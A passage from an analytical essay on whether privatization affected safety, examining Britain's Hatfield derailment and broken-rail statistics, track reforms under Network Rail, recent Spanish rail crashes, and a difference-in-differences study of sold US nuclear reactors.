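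New equipment can also change the accident trend, regardless of who owns the railway. Until the end of the 1990s, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade caused by trains passing red signals. It then fitted the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. When Evans allowed for the new system, his estimate of average deaths in train accidents for 2003 dropped from 4.1 a year to 2.5. He attributes the end of fatal red-signal accidents to the equipment, not to privatization. Most of the system's benefit came after 1994–2003, the period he used to judge privatization, so it distorts that comparison less than it would a longer one.

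Evans's 2020 update of the British figures covers 1967–2019 and puts the average decline at 7.4% a year, steeper than British Rail achieved. By the end of 2019 Britain had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun, though RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* lists two fatal train accidents since. The steeper decline isn't clear evidence for privatization, because the new braking system contributed to it and Network Rail, which has no shareholders, has owned the track since 2002.

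The updates also give a reason not to rely on past accidents alone. A trend fitted to fatal accidents keeps falling as long as none occur, even if the failures that could cause one are still happening. The rail industry's safety body, RSSB, estimates the same risk by modelling precursor events and the crashes they could lead to. For 2016, its model estimated an average of 2.3 deaths a year in collisions, derailments and overruns, compared with 0.9 from Evans's trend. RSSB's estimates have been higher than Evans's in every comparison since 2001.

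Evans's totals combine accidents caused by drivers, signals, trains and track, so they can also hide changes in particular causes. If better driver training offset the effect of neglected rails, the neglect would be visible only in the causes of individual derailments.

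## Tracing an accident to its causes: Hatfield and Britain's broken rails

The derailment near Hatfield on 17 October 2000 is the best-known case of neglected track on Britain's privatized railway. An express from London to Leeds left the track at about 115 mph after a cracked rail shattered on a curve, and four people died. Railtrack owned the rail, and a private contractor, Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance, inspected and repaired it. Both companies had known for many months that the rail was in poor condition. The break-up of British Rail, the new contracts and a long decline in track renewal could all have contributed to their failure to act, so it is hard to say how much of it private ownership explains.

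### From a known defect to a derailment

The rail was only five years old. Engineers had laid it in 1995 to replace rail from 1982, according to the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local account that draws on Adrian Gray's book about accidents on the line. Prosecutors later told a court that the fault had been known for 21 months before the crash, since about January 1999. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), an outlet hostile to privatization, reported on a leaked draft of the industry's own inquiry. By its account, someone had proposed replacing the rail within six months, but workers smoothed the surface instead.

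Late in 1999 a defective rail in Durham alarmed Railtrack's engineers, who reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line. They ranked the curves at Hatfield and nearby Welham Green among the most urgent sites. They planned to replace the Welham Green rail in May 2000, then brought the job forward to April. The new rail arrived on 28 April and lay beside the track for almost six months. Work at Hatfield had overrun, and some of the new dates suggested for Welham Green were as late as the start of 2001. Railway Gazette reported that, after the crash, Railtrack said the replacement had been due in November and should have happened sooner.

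While the old rail stayed in use, safety depended on slowing the trains or catching the damage before it became critical. Railtrack set no speed restriction, which the official investigators treated as part of the direct cause. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the train was travelling at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as poor, and Railtrack should have replaced the rail or lowered the speed limit.

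Balfour Beatty's staff inspected the curve every week, including the week before the crash. Anyone standing on the track could see an approaching express only about four seconds before it arrived, so the inspectors often worked from the path beside the line. According to the World Socialist Web Site, they told the industry inquiry that they could not see the top of the rail from there.

Ultrasonic testing, which uses echoes to find cracks inside steel, did not make up for this. In places the surface of the rail had flaked away (spalling). As Hazell explains in *Rail management improvements and the reduction in broken rails since 2000*, the probes could not make proper contact with the damaged surface, so much of the rail was probably untestable. A rail too damaged to test ought to be a warning, but the industry added rules for such rails only after Hatfield.

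When the rail broke, the locomotive and first two coaches stayed on the track and the other coaches derailed. The buffet car hit the supports for the overhead wires and lost its roof. All four people who died were in that car. Most accounts report just over 70 people injured, though 4NI's *Hatfield rail crash fine reduced* (2006) gives 102. The first 35 metres of failed rail broke into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres stayed whole, and the 54 metres after that also fragmented.

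### How rolling contact fatigue breaks a rail

The cracks came from rolling contact fatigue, damage that builds up as wheels repeatedly pass over the same steel. A train wheel touches the rail over an area about the size of a five-pence coin, according to Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack*. The wheel presses down on this patch and drags along it, especially on curves. After enough passes, hairline cracks form at the surface and grow into the rail at a shallow angle. Once they are about 30 mm long, they tend to turn steeply downward, and the rail becomes much more likely to break.

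Most broken rails snap fairly cleanly, but fatigue cracks lie close together, so in severe cases the rail shatters and the wheel has nothing to run on. Closely spaced cracks can also make ultrasonic tests less reliable, because they mask one another's echoes.

Whether the cracks become dangerous depends partly on whether fatigue makes them grow faster than the rail wears. Ordinary wear removes a little steel from the surface and can take young cracks with it. Hazell describes two changes that made dangerous cracks more likely. Newer trains wore the rail less, or in different places, so they left cracks that older trains would have rubbed away. Railtrack was also laying a harder type of rail, the type that failed at Hatfield. It wore more slowly but was more brittle, so cracks grew faster once they had formed.

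The curve at Welham Green also made cracking more likely. Its radius was 1,462 metres, and researchers later found that the risk was highest at about 1,500 metres. Railways can control the problem by grinding off a thin layer of rail that wear would once have removed.

According to Ingenia, track and trains could both comply with the industry's safety standards and still produce these cracks. After the crash Railtrack found them in rails of various ages, some less than a year old, so replacing the oldest rails first would not have removed the danger.

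### The findings, the trial and the end of Railtrack

The Office of Rail Regulation's final report, published in July 2006, named two underlying causes: Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. One of the Railtrack managers responsible for quality standards had told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although his job description called for excellent knowledge of both.

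In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, the engineer Roger Kemp objects that the inquiry looked too narrowly at maintenance. He finds almost nothing in its report of about 250 pages on how the railway had come to depend on inspectors catching these cracks. He puts much of the blame on how the government organized the industry at privatization.

In 2003, prosecutors charged five managers and two companies, Balfour Beatty and Network Rail, with manslaughter and safety offences. Network Rail had taken over Railtrack's liabilities. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers, and the court cleared Balfour Beatty of corporate manslaughter. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to the safety charge in July 2005, and the court convicted Network Rail in September.

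The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. Balfour Beatty's fine was about five times the previous English record for a safety offence, according to the trade magazine Building. In July 2006 the Court of Appeal cut the fine to £7.5 million because it was out of proportion to Network Rail's, as Taylor reported in *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m* (2006). Balfour Beatty continued to argue that the whole industry had failed.

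These fines were small compared with the cost of the disruption. Nobody knew how many other rails were in the same state, because each maintenance contractor kept its own records and there was no national database. Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on 19 October. Gerald Corbett, then its chief executive, told Christian Wolmar in *Ex Railtrack boss Gerald Corbett explains what happened at ladbroke Grove* that the company limited trains to 20 mph wherever a crack was longer than 30 mm. By his account, it expected about 300 such restrictions and had 1,800 three weeks later. He says engineers were afraid of manslaughter charges and contractors acted very cautiously.

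By late November, speed restrictions covered nearly 700 km of the network. Railway Gazette reported that in January 2001 Railtrack put the total cost of its recovery programme at £580 million, including £400 million in compensation to train companies. The trade magazine Passenger Transport puts the eventual payments to operators at £1 billion and says they led to Railtrack's collapse. The government put the company into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, and Network Rail replaced it the following year. Corbett, who had left in November 2000, also blames his successors for repeatedly asking the government for money and for paying a dividend despite heavy losses.

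### Did privatization bring more broken rails?

Ministers gave Parliament yearly totals of broken rails on Railtrack's network, published in Hansard (2001), Parliament's official record. A second answer in Hansard (2002), based on figures from Railtrack, gives a different total for the final year.

| Financial year | Broken rails | Compared with 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 752 | |
| 1996–97 | 709 | −6% |
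| 1997–98 | 755 | 0% |
| 1998–99 | 952 | +27% |
| 1999–2000 | 919 | +22% |
| 2000–01 | 618 or 697 | −18% or −7% |

The 618 figure was provisional, so the later figure of 697 is probably more accurate. With either figure, the count fell by at least 24% in the year of the Hatfield crash. Some of the fall must have come from the slower trains and hurried rail replacement after the crash, but not all of it. In early November 2000 Corbett said that breaks were already down 30% for the year, and he credited a £100 million programme begun in 1999. The rail at Welham Green therefore shattered while breaks were falling nationally. They continued to fall, to 334 in 2003–04.

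The longer record suggests that broken rails were already a problem under British Rail. More than 700 breaks a year were typical in the 1980s, according to Network Rail. Hazell puts the number at around 670 in 1994, when Railtrack took over the track. The total was close to British Rail's for the first three years in the table, and nearly all of the increase came in 1998–99.

The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000) reported that passenger traffic had also grown by 27% since 1995–96, and freight traffic by 35%. If traffic had already grown that much by 1998–99, breaks per unit of passenger traffic had not changed, and breaks per unit of freight had fallen by about 6%.

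But neither measure is a good guide to track wear. Rails are worn by the weight that rolls over them, so engineers measure their use in gross tonnes, which include the train as well as its load. A full coach weighs only a little more than an empty one, so growth in passenger travel tends to overstate the extra weight on the track. Train-miles are a better guide, although they count a heavy freight train the same as a light commuter train. Breaks per million train-miles had been rising since 1989 and climbed rapidly to 2.92 in 1998–99, according to Railway Gazette.

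Gross tonnage would have had to grow by 27% in three years to account for the whole increase in broken rails. That seems unlikely, since train-kilometres grew by little more than a fifth over a decade, according to Evans's figures. Traffic probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. The extra traffic also doesn't excuse Railtrack, which collected charges for the additional trains and was responsible for keeping the track fit to carry them.

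Even the full increase in broken rails would do little to explain the deaths at Hatfield. In the 33 years after the Hither Green crash of 1967, derailments caused by broken rails had killed only two people. At roughly 700 breaks a year, that is at most two fatal derailments in about 23,000 breaks. The two worst years in the table together had about 370 more breaks than two years at the 1995–96 level. At the earlier rate of fatal derailments per break, those extra breaks had only about a 3% chance of causing one.

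The Hatfield rail was far more dangerous than an average broken rail, because it was cracked along much of its length and carried trains at 115 mph. The national count of broken rails could not show this kind of danger and may have helped to hide it. Hazell thinks it highly likely that staff attributed many breaks caused by rolling contact fatigue to manufacturing flaws inside the steel. The two kinds of broken surface look similar to an untrained eye.

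### What the regulators knew before the crash

The authorities had been worried about broken rails for more than a year. In the winter of 1998–99 the main line between London and Rugby had 53 rail breaks in five months, up from 12 a year earlier, Railway Gazette reported in June 1999. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, ordered Railtrack to replace track in the Severn Tunnel that year. Railtrack's predecessors had renewed those rails about every six years because salt and damp weakened them.

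The HSE called the problem "corrosion-assisted fatigue". It found that Railtrack had lengthened the interval without fully assessing the risk, according to *Track condition has deteriorated in private hands* (Clement and Schaefer, 2000).

In August 1999 the HSE announced a 21% rise in broken rails and threatened enforcement. That month Tom Winsor, the Rail Regulator, who oversaw Railtrack's charges and licence, told the company that the figures were clear evidence it was failing to manage its assets. In October a minister told Parliament that inspectors had ordered an urgent action plan, and acknowledged that extreme damage to rails could derail a train (Hansard, 1999).

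Winsor wrote again on 4 August 2000, ten weeks before the crash. He now treated the number of broken rails as prima facie evidence that Railtrack was breaching its licence, which required it to maintain the network in line with best practice. He also ordered a study from TTCI, an American railway consultancy.

The consultants reported on 9 November, three weeks after the derailment. They blamed rising traffic, worsening track quality, heavy reliance on manual ultrasonic inspection and a fall in rail renewals over the previous 30 years, according to BBC News' *Railtrack criticised over broken rails* (2000). The state had owned the track for about 26 of those years. But the consultants found that Railtrack performed "significantly worse" than comparable passenger railways in Europe and the United States. It had about as many broken rails per mile of track as North American freight railways,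 whose trains are much heavier.

All these warnings concerned the network as a whole. Railtrack and its contractors kept local records of track condition, but the National Audit Office found in April 2000 that the company still had no effective way to combine such records into a national picture for many of its assets. The regulators knew that some rail might derail a train, but the people who knew which rails were most likely to do so worked for Railtrack and Balfour Beatty.

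### Which change was to blame?

The backlog inherited from British Rail poorly explains the broken rail at Hatfield, which was laid in 1995 and so was not part of a backlog of old track. At most, the backlog may have contributed indirectly, by adding to the replacement work that competed for workers and for time on the line.

In a 1999 letter to Railway Gazette, *On rail breaks*, the engineer Stuart Grassie noted that Railtrack expected to replace only 0.8% of its rail a year, compared with a European norm of about 2%. At 0.8%, the average rail would have to last 125 years instead of 50. In the 1980s, British Rail had replaced rail about as fast as other European railways, but its rate had since fallen.

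Grassie thought a railway could safely renew less of its rail. A North American freight railway had cut its renewal rate from 2.4% to 0.75% between 1982 and 1994 and had fewer rail defects as well. It did so by grinding 88% of its track a year instead of 17%. Britain was grinding well under 10%, so Railtrack was trying to make rails last longer without the treatment that had made this possible in North America.

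Cost-cutting by private owners may not explain the decision to grind less. Hazell says that British Rail never had much grinding equipment and that Railtrack reduced it further. According to *The Politics of Fear* in The Spectator, Railtrack's engineers stopped grinding in 1995, when the state still owned the company. The share of track rated satisfactory or better also fell before the flotation, from 90% in 1994 to 87% in 1996, then recovered to 89% by 1998. However, the government was already preparing Railtrack for sale in the years before the flotation, so they are not typical of state ownership.

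The National Audit Office reported that Railtrack expected to spend about £750 million more on maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001 than the £10.5 billion forecast in its prospectus. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that shareholders deprived the network of money, but it doesn't show that the spending was enough. Nobody had agreed with Railtrack in 1995 what work the money should pay for, and traffic grew faster than its planners had expected.

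The pressure on costs is easier to see in the maintenance contracts. Corbett says the contractors received less money each year while more trains ran over the track, and that Balfour Beatty cut the size of its patrols. He believes a larger patrol would have seen the damage and asked for a speed restriction. Corbett has an obvious interest in blaming the contractor, but his account fits the evidence that staff were inspecting from beside the line. It is also close to what Hart and colleagues' model predicts for work whose quality is hard to check.

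Contracting out also divided decisions about the track between companies. Maintenance contractors had to recommend renewals, but Railtrack decided whether to carry them out, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Replacing the rail meant closing the line to trains, and Railtrack had to agree to that. Balfour Beatty's side told the industry inquiry that Railtrack had become more reluctant to allow closures. In 2002 the official investigators recommended making it clear who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions on badly worn track, which suggests that it had not been clear enough before.

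Railtrack was poorly equipped to overrule its contractors because it had lost much of its engineering knowledge. Corbett calls it a "fundamental flaw" that about 20,000 of 30,000 staff moved to the maintenance companies, taking with them most of the knowledge of the track's condition. British Rail's research centre had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's specification did not guard against it properly. Yet Kemp concedes that British Rail had never addressed the problem in its requirements for new trains. An undivided railway would have kept more of the relevant experts, but British Rail had not made full use of them.

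Railtrack's contracts with train operators gave it a direct financial reason to put off the work. Under the terms approved in 1995, it earned bonuses for reducing delays and paid penalties for causing them. The bonuses came to £25 million in 1998–99. A speed restriction at Welham Green would have delayed every express on the line. Gray's summary of the final report describes a company biased towards punctuality and markedly reluctant to slow trains.

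This is a serious problem for the theory that costly stoppages make private owners careful. The disruption after Hatfield cost Railtrack at least £400 million in compensation and helped destroy the company, so in hindsight replacing the rail on time would have been extremely profitable. But the managers who postponed the job were avoiding certain, minor delays at the risk of an unlikely but enormous loss. A state-owned company with strict punctuality targets could have the same incentive to postpone repairs.

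Contracting out and payments for delays therefore explain more about this crash than the inherited backlog does. The pursuit of profit probably made both worse, but most of the contracts dated from when the government reorganized the railway, before it sold Railtrack's shares.

### Would British Rail have prevented it?

Wolmar believes that it would. In a magazine article less than two weeks after the crash, *Did someone mention the N-word* (2000), he blamed incentives that tied profits to performance rather than safety. He returned to the argument in a 2007 radio debate with Andrew Evans, which BBC News summarized in *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). Hatfield was his most obvious example, because poor communication between Railtrack and its contractor had left the rail unrepaired.

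Evans replied that, even if Wolmar was right about Hatfield, British Rail might have had other accidents instead. He said that about 150 people were probably alive who would have died if British Rail's earlier trend had continued. Nobody can identify those people or the accidents that would have killed them, whereas investigators can reconstruct Hatfield down to the fragments of rail. Investigators who start from accidents will therefore find the harm a reform has done but miss any harm it has prevented.

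Evans also suggested that the reform might have helped by making train operators legally responsible for safety. He thought this made their staff more conscious of it than British Rail's operating divisions would have been. Wolmar answered that nobody could prove what British Rail's trend would have been, since better technology and public demands for more spending might have sped up its progress.

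Both men can be right, partly because they were talking about different dangers. Most of the improvement in Evans's figures came from personal accidents, few of which are related to the condition of the rails. Privatization could have increased the danger from broken rails while passengers and staff became safer overall.

On the narrower question of the Welham Green rail, Wolmar's argument is slightly stronger. Under British Rail, an engineer could have slowed the trains without his employer having to pay another company a penalty. But British Rail also had hundreds of broken rails a year, one of which caused the Hither Green derailment. It would have faced the same fatigue cracks with little grinding equipment and, according to Corbett, no national database of track condition.

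Corbett now largely agrees with Wolmar about the structure. In 2026 he published a book about his time at Railtrack and told Wolmar that selling the maintenance companies had been "a huge mistake". But he does not object to private ownership in principle, and Railnews' *Former Railtrack chief predicts eventual reprivatisation* (2026) reports that he expects it to return. He would have preferred the government to sell a few regional railways that each owned its track and ran its own trains, much as Japan did in 1987. That arrangement would have avoided several of the failures that led to Hatfield, although the Amagasaki derailment shows that an integrated private railway can also put punctuality ahead of safety.

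## Checking the reverse change: British track after Railtrack

If private ownership made British track more dangerous, taking the track away from private owners should have made it safer. The end of Railtrack is a second test of privatization, on the same network and with many of the same staff. This test is also imperfect, because new money and equipment arrived at about the same time. The change also followed a notorious crash, and governments tend to reform railways after unusually bad years, after which safety figures would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

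### From Railtrack to Great British Railways

Network Rail bought Railtrack out of administration in October 2002. Network Rail had no shareholders, so any surplus went back into the railway, but official statisticians counted it as a private company. It took routine maintenance back from the contractors during 2004–05, according to *Independent Reporter A Annual Return 2005 Final Report* (2005), an audit of Network Rail's figures by the engineering firm Halcrow. In September 2014 the Office for National Statistics moved the company into the public sector to comply with European accounting rules. Network Rail then had to borrow from the government instead of the bond market, but it went on maintaining the track as before.

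The reversal is easier to study than the reform of the 1990s because it came in stages. Network Rail took over the track from the shareholder-owned Railtrack in 2002, took over maintenance from contractors about two years later, and formally became a public body ten years after that.

Passenger train operators are now returning to public ownership too. By 13 October 2026, ten of the 14 English operators under contract to the transport ministry were publicly owned, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). In November 2025 the government also introduced a Railways Bill to bring these operators and Network Rail into a single body, Great British Railways. The campaign group We Own It objects in *Read our letter to Heidi Alexander* that the bill would overturn the principle, set in a 2024 law, that train operators must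 be wholly public. In the Department for Transport's *Great British Railways rolling stock and infrastructure strategy* (2026), published on 12 October, the transport secretary was still describing what the new body will do, so it has no safety record to judge.

### Broken rails since the peak

The number of broken rails most directly measures whether the track improved. The table combines the parliamentary figures for Railtrack with later figures from Halcrow and Hazell.

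| Financial year | Track owner | Who did routine maintenance | Broken rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | Railtrack | Contractors | 952 |
| 2000–01 | Railtrack | Contractors | 697 |
| 2003–04 | Network Rail | Mostly contractors | 334 |
| 2004–05 | Network Rail | Moving to Network Rail's own staff | 322 |
| 2021–22 | Network Rail, as a public body | Network Rail's own staff | 68 |

The count fell by 93% from its peak, although traffic grew. Hazell puts the recent level at about 60 to 100 breaks a year.

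The number of broken rails had already fallen 65% by March 2004, or about 19% a year on average, while contractors did most of the maintenance. Over the next 18 years, with maintenance in-house, it fell by an average of between 8% and 9% a year. Breaks fell by only 12 in the year of the handover, which could easily be chance, and they rose slightly in two of Network Rail's regions. But one year is too short to judge the handover, because cracks can take years to break a rail.

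Halcrow gave the count of broken rails its top grades for reliability and accuracy. It had much less confidence in the count of rail defects, which Network Rail had corrected at the start of each of the previous four years. In 2004–05 the company recorded 30,778 isolated defects, 1.6% fewer than it first reported for the previous year but 14% more than the corrected figure for that year. The recorded length of continuously damaged rail had grown over three years to almost 1,400 miles, even as breaks became rarer. Better inspection probably explains part of that growth, since engineers were finding damage that nobody had recorded before.

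### How engineers reduced the number of breaks

Before Hatfield, Railtrack had one large grinding machine, and only for part of each year. Older grinders typically covered one to four miles in a shift. After the crash, it invested in machines with 64 grinding stones that needed only one pass, covered more than 20 miles in a shift and could work without closing the line. Engineers also began to grind the rail on curves into a shape that took pressure off its inner corner, where many cracks start. Grinding removes only the shallowest cracks, so the railway now also uses milling machines that cut deeper.

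Engineers also became better at finding cracks. British Rail had relied mainly on staff who walked the line with ultrasonic probes, which concentrated on the centre of the rail and often missed damage near its edges. It also had one ultrasonic test train, but many engineers lost confidence in it because staff on foot often could not find the defects it reported. In 2001–02 Railtrack made its testing contractors adopt better equipment from the specialist firm Sperry, and this equipment later went onto the test trains. Network Rail's trains now also carry eddy-current sensors, which create small electric currents in the steel. Cracks disturb these currents, so engineers can measure the cracks and decide whether to grind or replace the rail.

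Other changes dealt with the management failures at Hatfield. A few years after the crash, a national database replaced the contractors' separate records. New rules required engineers to review and reduce the risk whenever they postponed a renewal, and to act on rail that ultrasound could not test. Both rules would have applied to the Hatfield rail. Network Rail also set limits on sharp dips in the track, where many rails had broken. Railtrack had begun adding trackside detectors in 2000, and these identified trains whose damaged wheels were hammering the rails.

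Railtrack therefore began much of the work, including a huge programme of rail replacement. But it was insolvent from October 2001, so its later decisions are weak evidence of what a private owner would freely choose. The national database and the eddy-current sensors came later, under Network Rail.

Spending rose as well. Outside the West Coast Main Line, which had its own modernization programme, the amount of track renewed grew steadily until 2003–04, and total spending on renewals peaked that year. In 2004–05 spending on renewing the core network fell significantly and the railway replaced 8.8% less rail, yet the condition of the track generally improved. This is only weak evidence that money did not matter, because new rail can last for decades and the track would still have been benefiting from earlier spending.

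### Accidents under Network Rail

A failure by Network Rail's own staff led to the first fatal derailment caused by a track fault under its ownership. On 23 February 2007 an express derailed at faulty points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, and one passenger died. Points have movable rails that steer trains from one track to another, and the bars holding those rails the right distance apart had failed. Five days earlier, a supervisor had missed an inspection that should have revealed the damage. Investigators also found that Network Rail did not fully understand how points of this type behaved under load or what maintenance they needed. Moving maintenance in-house had not removed the danger of defective points, which had killed seven people at Potters Bar in 2002, when a contractor maintained the track.

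The next fatal derailment, at Carmont in Scotland on 12 August 2020, killed three people. Heavy rain washed stones from a badly built drain onto the track, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). A private contractor, Carillion, had built the drain for Network Rail. Network Rail had brought routine maintenance in-house, but it still depended on contractors for construction and on its own checks of their work.

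On 21 October 2024 two passenger trains belonging to Transport for Wales, a publicly owned operator, collided head-on at about 30 mph near Talerddig in Wales, and one passenger died. One train should have stopped in a passing loop but slid past it on slippery rails. Its equipment for dropping sand to improve grip had not worked, and it had approached the loop too fast for the conditions.

Between Grayrigg and Carmont, Britain's main lines went more than 13 years without a fatal derailment or a fatal collision between trains. Extrapolating British Rail's trend gives about seven such accidents in that time, even without any growth in traffic. The braking system fitted around 2000 probably prevented two or three of them. If about four were still expected, the probability of having none was about 2%. But that figure makes the gap look more unusual than it was, because measuring from one accident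 to the next picks out a quiet period.

More recent figures are less encouraging. *Rail safety* (2025), the yearly statistics from the rail regulator ORR, lists 23 potentially high-risk train accidents on the main line in 2024–25, after three years of increases. Trains passed red signals without permission 305 times, up from a low of 203 during the pandemic.

Some of the failures at Hatfield have also recurred under public ownership. In March 2024 an embankment collapsed under a passenger train at Grange-over-Sands. Andrew Hall, then Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, wrote in RAIB's report that several parties had known about a flooding problem there and had failed for years to resolve it fully, and that a short-term fix had in effect become permanent.

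### Adamuz: a broken rail on state-owned track

A crash in Spain provides a comparison with Hatfield because the state still owns the track there. On 18 January 2026 a high-speed train run by the private operator Iryo derailed near Adamuz in Andalusia, on a line owned by the state company Adif. It collided with a train run by the state operator Renfe, and 46 people died.

Within five days, the official investigators, CIAF (2026), reported that a rail had broken at a weld. They found matching notches on the wheels of the derailed train and of three trains that had passed earlier, which suggested that the rail was already broken when the Iryo train arrived. By November they had stronger evidence. *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that the voltage in the track circuit dropped from 2.182 to 1.540 volts the evening before the derailment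 and stayed there. The rail had apparently been broken for about 22 hours, while 47 trains ran over it.

Track circuits pass a small current through the rails to show whether a train is present. A broken rail can interrupt the current, but the circuits do not reliably detect breaks. Adif recorded 44 broken rails from 2017 onwards. Its track monitoring systems detected 18 of them, track workers found 17 and train drivers noticed the other nine.

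According to RTVE's *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa* (2026), experts in the court case think a badly made weld most likely caused the break, combined with ground that gave way and the forces of moving trains. RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026) reports that the Guardia Civil, the police force investigating the crash, told the judge that the weld did not comply with the rules, that the line had an abnormal number of defects, and that Adif had received warnings. The accident investigators have not yet published their final report.

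The Adamuz crash closely resembles Hatfield. Old rail alone does not explain either break. The Hatfield rail was five years old, and the Adamuz weld joined rail from 1989 to rail from 2023 (Barbotta, 2026, *Adamuz train crash*). Each track owner also knew of a general danger before the crash. Adif knew of a written warning from 2024 that described a "catastrophic" risk that broken rails would go undetected (Diario de Navarra, 2026, *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara*). But at Hatfield the companies knew which rail was bad, while nobody seems to have realized that the rail at Adamuz had broken.

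Adamuz is good evidence that a state-owned company can make mistakes like Railtrack's. It cannot show whether state ownership makes such mistakes more or less likely, because Spain never sold its track and has no period of private ownership to compare with. Adif also hires contractors for much of its track work, as Railtrack did.

A second disaster struck the same line on 28 October 2026, when a Renfe train ran into a stationary Iryo train near Urda, killing 69 people (Bustos, *One month since the Urda tragedy*, 2026). The transport minister said Adif's control centre had cleared the Renfe train to run normally despite a red signal (Xinhua, *Two deadly crashes in nine months*, 2026). The crash had no obvious connection to the condition of the rails.

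### How much credit belongs to ownership?

Public ownership probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement after Railtrack. British Rail was publicly owned too, and more than 700 rails a year were breaking on its network in the 1980s. After Railtrack, the count fell to about a tenth of that. Private owners can also look after rails well. North American freight railways were grinding their track intensively years before Railtrack did.

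The shock of the Hatfield crash and the money that followed probably explain most of the rapid fall in rail breaks up to 2004. Engineers inspected the whole network in the weeks after the crash, and large research and rail replacement programmes began while Railtrack still owned the track. Breaks had started to fall before the crash, under a programme Railtrack began in 1999. Better technology probably explains much of the slower decline since 2004, and a private owner could have bought the same machines.

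Ending the maintenance contracts may have helped more than removing the shareholders. A single employer could more easily keep one set of records and apply the same standards everywhere, and nobody had to decide which company should act on a bad rail. A private company could also have ended the contracts. Far fewer rails broke even though Network Rail still had to compensate train operators for delays, and so still had a financial reason to avoid slowing trains.

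Ownership may have mattered indirectly, through funding. Network Rail could borrow with government backing and paid no dividends, while investors and ministers had lost confidence in Railtrack. The whole network changed hands at once, so no lines stayed with Railtrack to show what it would have achieved with the same funds.

Great British Railways will change the structure again by combining publicly owned track and trains in one organization. Hall thinks this could help the two sides work together on shared risks, such as trains taking junctions too fast. He warns that the improvement is "not a given", because many large organizations work in silos, and says it will take active effort from senior managers.

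## Comparing sold plants with unsold ones: US nuclear reactors

Unlike the privatization of Britain's railway, the American reactor sales left a comparison group with its old owners. Utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to merchant generators and kept the other 55. The NRC regulated the safety of both groups. New technology, new safety rules and growing experience should have affected both about equally, so the unsold reactors show roughly what would have happened at the sold ones without a sale.

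A comparison group is essential because American reactors, like British and Japanese trains, were improving anyway. Davis and Wolfram calculate that the average reactor produced 75% of its design capacity in the 1990s and 92% in the 2000s.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences compares the change at plants that utilities sold with the change at plants that they kept:

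*effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (U₁ − U₀)*

Here *S* is the average for sold plants and *U* is the average for unsold ones. 0 marks the years before the sales and 1 marks the years after. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Unsold reactors | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Estimated effect of the sales | | | −0.4 |

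Shutdowns fell by 0.8 a year at the sold reactors and by 0.4 at the unsold ones, so the method attributes only the 0.4 difference to the sales. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here, but the estimate depends on the assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without any sales.

Several facts make this assumption plausible for the American reactors. At the end of 1998 the two groups were similar in average size (922 and 960 megawatts) and age (18.8 and 18.4 years). State policy also decided most of the sales. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors changed hands or none did. Yozwiak (2025), who studied the sale of coal, oil and gas plants under the same reforms in *Gold-Plate or Glint*, explains that policymakers largely prompted the sales to keep any one company from dominating the new wholesale markets. That motive had little to do with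 how well a particular reactor was running, so buyers had limited scope to pick plants that were about to improve.

The groups did differ in location. Half of the sold reactors were in the Northeast, where utilities sold every reactor they had, while two-thirds of the unsold ones were in the South. Anything that happened in only one of these regions could distort the comparison.

### The rise in output

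Davis and Wolfram applied the method to the monthly output of all 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009, using this equation:

*Yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + δᵢ + ωₜ + εᵢₜ*

*Y* is the output of reactor *i* in month *t*, as a percentage of its design capacity. *D* is 0 until the reactor's sale and 1 afterwards, so *β* is the effect of the sale in percentage points. *X* is the reactor's age. *δᵢ* is a constant for each reactor, which removes lasting differences such as size and design. *ωₜ* is a constant for each month, which removes anything that affected all reactors at once. *ε* is the remaining variation.

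| What the estimate allows for | Effect of a sale on output, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Month only | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Month, reactor and age (main estimate) | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus the number of other reactors the operator runs | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Main estimate without the Northeast | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Main estimate without ten reactors that had very long outages in 1996–98 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
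| Main estimate, allowing for those outages and the three years after each | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The first estimate is lower because it doesn't account for the sold reactors' worse performance before the sales. The main estimate is five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also holds when the whole Northeast is excluded, which makes a purely regional cause less likely. Davis and Wolfram put the extra electricity at about 42 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth roughly $2.5 billion.

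The new owners achieved this mainly by keeping the reactors running for more of the year. Daily records for 1999–2009 show that a sale added 13 or 14 operating days a year. Outages, which typically lasted 21 days, became about six days shorter on average, though that estimate is not statistically significant. The new owners also raised the reactors' maximum power somewhat. When running, sold and unsold reactors operated at about the same share of their maximum power.

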